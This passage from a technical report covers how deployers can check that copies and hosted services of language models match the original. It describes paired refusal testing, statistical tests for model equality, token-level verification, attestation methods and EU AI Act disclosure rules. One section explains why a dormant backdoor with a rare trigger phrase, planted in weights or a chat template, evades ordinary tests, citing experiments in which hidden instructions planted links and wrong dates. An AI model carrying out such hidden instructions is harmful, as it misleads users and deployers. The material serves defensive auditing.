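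Sending the same 400 requests to both models gives a more precise answer, because some requests are harder than others and pairing removes that source of variation. The results might look like this:

| | Copy refuses | Copy answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference refuses** | 356 | 24 |
| **Reference answers** | 4 | 16 |

The refusal rates are still 95% and 90%, but only the 28 requests that just one model refused affect the difference, and they split 24 to 4. If the models were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 5,500 tests. The interval for the difference narrows to about 2.5 to 7.5 points. A person can also read all 28 pairs of replies to catch grading mistakes, as Kadadekar did.

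Random sampling also adds noise. Drawing several replies to each request reduces it, but the overall margin of error shrinks less than one might expect. If each model gives $k$ replies to each of $n$ requests, the variance of the measured difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{requests}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{draws}}}{k}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{requests}}$ is how much the true difference varies from one request to another, and $\sigma^2_{\text{draws}}$ is the variation from random sampling. Repeats shrink only the second part. Suppose the two parts are equal in the insurer's test. Five replies per request would then cut the margin of error from 2.5 points to about 2.0, while using the same 2,000 replies per model on 2,000 different requests would cut it to about 1.1. Repeats are still useful for finding requests that a model answers only occasionally.

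A deployer who wants to show that a copy is as safe as the original should decide before testing how large a loss is acceptable. With 400 paired requests, a copy would just meet Gringras's 2-point standard if the two models disagreed on 20 requests and each was the safer one on 10. The 90% interval for the difference would then extend about 1.8 points either side of zero.

### Why ordinary tests miss a dormant backdoor

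A copy could pass all of these refusal tests and still contain a backdoor. Suppose its trigger is a phrase that occurs in one of every 100,000 messages. A test with 400 ordinary requests has about a 0.4% chance of including the phrase. A service that handles a million messages a day would receive it about ten times a day.

A larger test set wouldn't help much, because a tester has almost no chance of guessing the trigger. A vocabulary of 10,000 common words allows $10^{20}$ five-word phrases. The hidden instruction may also have nothing to do with refusals. In Fogel and colleagues' experiments, for example, hidden instructions produced wrong dates and planted links. A grader looking for harmful answers could miss these even when the trigger appears.

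A deployer can find a backdoor in a chat template by comparing the file with the original, because the added logic is visible in the text. A backdoor in the weights is much harder to find. A hash can show that a repackager changed the weights, but if the developer's own release contains the backdoor, the deployer has no clean copy to compare it with.

### Hosted models: do two services give the same replies?

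A customer who can't inspect a host's files can still collect replies from the host and from a trusted copy and test whether they come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text of the replies. It measures how similar the replies are within each service and between the two:

$$\text{MMD} = \overline{k(a,a')} + \overline{k(b,b')} - 2\,\overline{k(a,b)}$$

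Here $a$ and $a'$ are two replies from the trusted copy, $b$ and $b'$ are two from the host, and $k$ counts the positions at which two replies have the same character or token. The bars denote averages over pairs of replies to the same prompt. If both services run the same model in the same way, replies from different services resemble each other as much as replies from the same service do, and the result is close to zero.

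To judge whether a result is too large to be chance, the tester can pool the two sets of replies, split them at random many times and recompute the result for each split. If the original result is larger than 95% of the recomputed ones, the difference between the two sets is statistically significant.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected compression and watermarking about three times in four (median power 77.4%). It also usually detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Detecting fine-tuning is useful for safety because even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

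Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies offering four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from Meta's weights, some by as much as a different model would. Perplexity's services failed every test, while those from Azure, DeepInfra and Together AI passed every one. Liang co-founded Together AI, which did not see the results before publication. Each audit cost less than a dollar but couldn't show why a service differed.

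Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the test detected 8-bit compression of smaller models less than 20% of the time. For larger models, it did no better than chance if the host used the compressed model for only a fifth of the requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a similar difference by size using Gao and colleagues' data. A simple text classifier could almost perfectly identify compressed copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but it did no better than chance with the 8-billion-parameter one.

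Simpler checks work less well. Asking a model what it is is unreliable because a system prompt can tell it to give another name. Cai and colleagues compared replies from several hosts with replies from their own copies of the models at temperature 0, and the texts never matched exactly across 100 requests. For most of the models they compressed, benchmark scores barely changed. Log probabilities, the model's scores for each token, are more sensitive, but 4 of the 11 providers they listed in March 2025 did not return them.

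Newer tests cost less to run. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on how often models give particular answers when asked to choose at random. One model might pick the number 7 in 60% of its replies and another in 30%. The test asks five such questions, with choices of letters, numbers or colors, 50 times each. It compares the answers with 1,000 stored ones per question from a trusted service and combines the five results into a single p-value.

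The test was tried on 16 current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and gpt-oss-120b, with each model substituted for each of the others. For the four models examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. One audit of those models cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus up to $0.96 to build the stored reference. All the substitutes were different released models, so these results don't show how well the test would detect a compressed or fine-tuned copy.

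Miao and colleagues also changed the packaging but not the model. Claude still passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes such as a neutral system prompt, but DeepSeek Flash almost never passed after moderate ones such as a request for lowercase answers. A deployer therefore can't tell from a failed test whether the model was substituted or the system prompt was altered. In either case, the failure is useful to a deployer worried about safety. A pass is less informative, because Claude and DeepSeek passed every time under some of the largest changes.

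All these tests compare replies only on the prompts used. *Real Money, Fake Models* ran Gao and colleagues' test on mathematics and science questions and on two sets of harmful requests, which are more relevant to refusals than a request for a random color. The paper cautions that passing the test doesn't certify a service as faithful. A dishonest host could also recognize well-known test prompts and send only those to the right model.

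### Hosted models: checking individual tokens

A customer who has the open weights can run a much stricter test. In November 2025, *DiFR* introduced Token-DiFR, a method that checks each token a host returns. Many inference engines choose a token by adding a random number to every logit and taking the highest total. Anyone who knows the seed can recreate those random numbers, which makes the choice almost deterministic.

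The check works as follows:

1. The host generates a reply with a known seed.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished reply through a trusted copy of the model, which takes a single pass.
3. At each position, the verifier recreates the random numbers and finds the token that the trusted copy would have chosen.
4. If the host's token is different, the verifier records how far its total falls below the highest one.

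In symbols, the score for a host's token $t$ is

$$\delta_t = \max_i\,(z_i + \tau g_i) - (z_t + \tau g_t)$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ in the trusted copy, $\tau$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is the random number from the seed. The score is zero when the tokens match, which happened more than 98% of the time between honest setups. Small mismatches are normal because of rounding, so the verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with known honest runs.

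This method detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory at lower precision, typically needed 1,000 to 5,000. The hardest change to detect was a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. With one Qwen3 model and a mixture of honest hardware, the standard score could not reliably detect it even with 10,000 tokens. At a few dollars per million tokens, 10,000 tokens cost a few cents, plus the cost of running the trusted copy.

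Few hosts let customers set the seed and disclose how they use it. But at temperature 0 there are no random numbers, so anyone can run the test without the host's help. The researchers did this in November 2025 with five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 tokens per company. Groq's results were close to those from the original weights, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit compression it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. From the replies, the researchers found that Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older Llama chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

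The verifier could detect this packaging difference from the outside because it builds the prompt with its own template. If the host adds an unexpected instruction, the probabilities change and the verifier sees mismatched tokens. But a test at temperature 0 can't check the sampling settings customers normally use, and a dishonest host could behave well only at that temperature.

The sampling step can fail even at a developer's own service. *DiFR* cites a bug that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, which for weeks had kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens. A bug like that could affect safety if the most likely token began a refusal.

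Other methods need more cooperation from the host. In a second method from *DiFR*, the host sends a compressed record of the model's internal state. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the host commits to a record of internal features before it knows what the customer will check. *From Models to Services* (2026) reviews zkLLM, which produces a mathematical proof that the host did the computation correctly, and *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only randomly chosen parts of the computation. Cai and colleagues favor trusted hardware, whose processor isolates the software and certifies what it has loaded.

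| Method | Cost | Detection or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed internal state (*DiFR*) | From under 1 to about 30 bytes per token | Detects 4-bit compression from 2 tokens; can't check how the host drew them |
| Committed features | 18.5% extra work for a single request, at most 2.1% in batches of 32 | Caught every substitution tested, on models with up to 9 billion parameters |
| Full proof (zkLLM) | Just under 15 minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model | A 2,000-token reply would take about 18 days |
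| Sampled proofs | Less than a full proof | About a 1.9% chance of catching a single bad step in one 70-billion-parameter setup |
| Trusted hardware | About 3% lower throughput on a busy server, 15% with one request at a time | Needs special processors and published hashes |

A 1.9% chance of detection could still deter cheating, but *Seal, Then Sample* calculates that the penalty would have to exceed about 54 times the gain from cheating, or 537 times if the customer audited only a tenth of the work. Trusted hardware looks the most practical of these checks. It could cover the template and system prompt as well as the weights if the host includes them in what the processor certifies.

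### What developers and hosts need to publish

Every check in this section compares a copy with something the developer or a trusted service has provided. For a deployer to run them all, the developer would need to publish:

- a signature covering every file, plus a separate hash of the chat template that people can check inside a repackaged file
- test conversations with the exact token numbers they should produce
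- the system prompt, sampling settings and software version used in its safety tests
- the refusal result for each test request, with the grader's instructions, so that others can make paired comparisons
- the same results without the system prompt

A host would need to disclose its engine, compression level, template and any added instructions, and let customers set the random seed. Moonshot and OpenAI could start by adding checks of refusals to the tests they already publish for hosts.

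Since August 2025, Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that build on those models. Annex XII lists the minimum: the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, release date, license, architecture and number of parameters. Developers must also describe the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, the relevant software versions where applicable, and the technical means needed to integrate the model, such as instructions for use and tools. They must also provide information about the training data.

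A chat template could reasonably count as part of the input format or the technical means of integration. But the annex doesn't mention templates, system prompts, sampling settings, hashes or signatures, and it doesn't require refusal rates. Annex XI requires developers of the most powerful models to document their safety evaluations for regulators, but not for downstream companies.

The Act also exempts the developers of many models in this report from supplying the Annex XII information. The exemption covers models released under a free and open-source license, with public weights, architecture and usage information, unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The annex applies to the model's provider, so it doesn't appear to require a separate hosting company to reveal its template or added instructions. A deployer who wants that information from a host will usually have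 to ask for it in the contract.
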